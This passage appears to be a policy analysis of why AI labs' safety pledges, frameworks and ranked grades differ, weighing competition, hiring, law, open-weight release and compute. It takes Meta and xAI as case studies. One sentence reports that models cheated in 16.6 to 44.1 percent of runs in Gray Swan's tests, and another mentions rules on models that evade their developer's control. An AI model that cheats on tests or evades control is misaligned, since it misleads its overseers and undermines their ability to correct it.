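Competition, unlike hiring, explains why several labs have retreated from their safety pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta choose staff in different ways, but all four have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted these changes as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. xAI had less to withdraw because, according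 to METR, its framework contained no conditions for halting development.

Anthropic loosened its promise even though nothing in the open letters suggests that its staff were becoming less worried at the time. This also counts against the view that staff concern leads to caution.

Some labs publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or alter the model. These labs can't withdraw a model after release or monitor its use, so many of the safeguards in other companies' safety frameworks don't work for them. DeepSeek and Mistral both release weights, and both have an F grade and no safety framework, although their founders and staff come from very different backgrounds.

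This pair suggests that open release affects safety practice, but other cases weaken that explanation. Meta published a framework while it was releasing its Llama models openly. In Gray Swan's tests, the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs, more than the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models but less than Grok 4.7, whose weights are closed.

A shortage of chips could explain why DeepSeek runs fewer safety tests, if it does, because testing uses chips that it could otherwise use for training. The shortage can't explain why DeepSeek has no safety framework, since writing one takes almost no computing. Nor can a lack of chips explain xAI's D- for risk assessment, because xAI has some of the largest computing clusters in the world.

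A lab's size doesn't decide whether it writes down any safety rules. METR's list includes Magic, a small American start-up that makes coding models, while Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, has published no framework. Size probably does affect how many tests a lab can run and document, since large companies can afford lawyers, policy staff and specialist testers.

We think the law and labs' leaders explain more of the differences in safety practice than hiring does, while competition pushes every lab in the same direction. Hiring could still have a small effect, particularly on how well a lab carries out the tests it has promised. Grades based on published documents would mostly not reflect this.

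### Meta after the hires

Changes over time at a single lab are a better test of whether staff beliefs matter than comparisons between labs, because the country and the founder stay the same. New staff can't have caused a change that came before they arrived, and they are a doubtful cause of a change that labs without such hires also made at the same time.

Meta first published its safety framework in February 2025, about four months before Zuckerberg announced his new team, so the team's star hires can't have been the reason it has one. In December 2025, about half a year after they arrived, Meta was still sixth in the institute's ranking, with a D. By the following summer it was fourth, with a D+, partly because xAI and Zhipu, which had been ahead of it, fell.

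Some of Meta's improvement was real. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-, its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, and its rules now cover loss of control. The new researchers could have pushed for the loss-of-control rules, and Shengjia Zhao's later comments suggest he would have approved. But SB 53, which explicitly covers models that evade their developer's control, took effect between the two reports and is a simpler explanation for those rules.

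The safety specialists from Virtue AI had no part in the improvement, because they joined after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

A year is also a short time for new staff to affect everything the reviewers look at. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for its record on children's safety, and both involve parts of the company that have little to do with its AI researchers.

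### xAI after the departures

xAI fell from fourth to seventh between the two reports, and all of Musk's remaining co-founders left in the same months. It is tempting to connect the two. The company's grade for governance dropped from D to F, and its grade for information sharing from C to D.

But DeepSeek's overall grade also fell from D to F, and DeepSeek had kept nearly all its staff. Zhipu and OpenAI slipped as well. The institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since the winter, which may have made it harder to get a good grade. xAI also didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition, and not answering counts against a company under information sharing. The people who would have filled it in may have left, or SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares, may have told staff to say less.

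The departures of 2026 can't have caused some of xAI's weaknesses, which were there earlier. xAI already had an F for current harms in the winter report, before most of the founders left. The Grok model that came last in the Stanford test dates from July 2025, when at least nine of the twelve founders were still there.

An earlier loss of staff could have mattered more. Devin Kim alleges that most of xAI's safety team left after the company dismissed him in September 2025. If they left that autumn, their departure did not keep xAI from ranking fourth in December, ahead of Meta. That would mean either that the team had little influence on anything the reviewers could see, or that grades based on published documents take many months to reflect departures.
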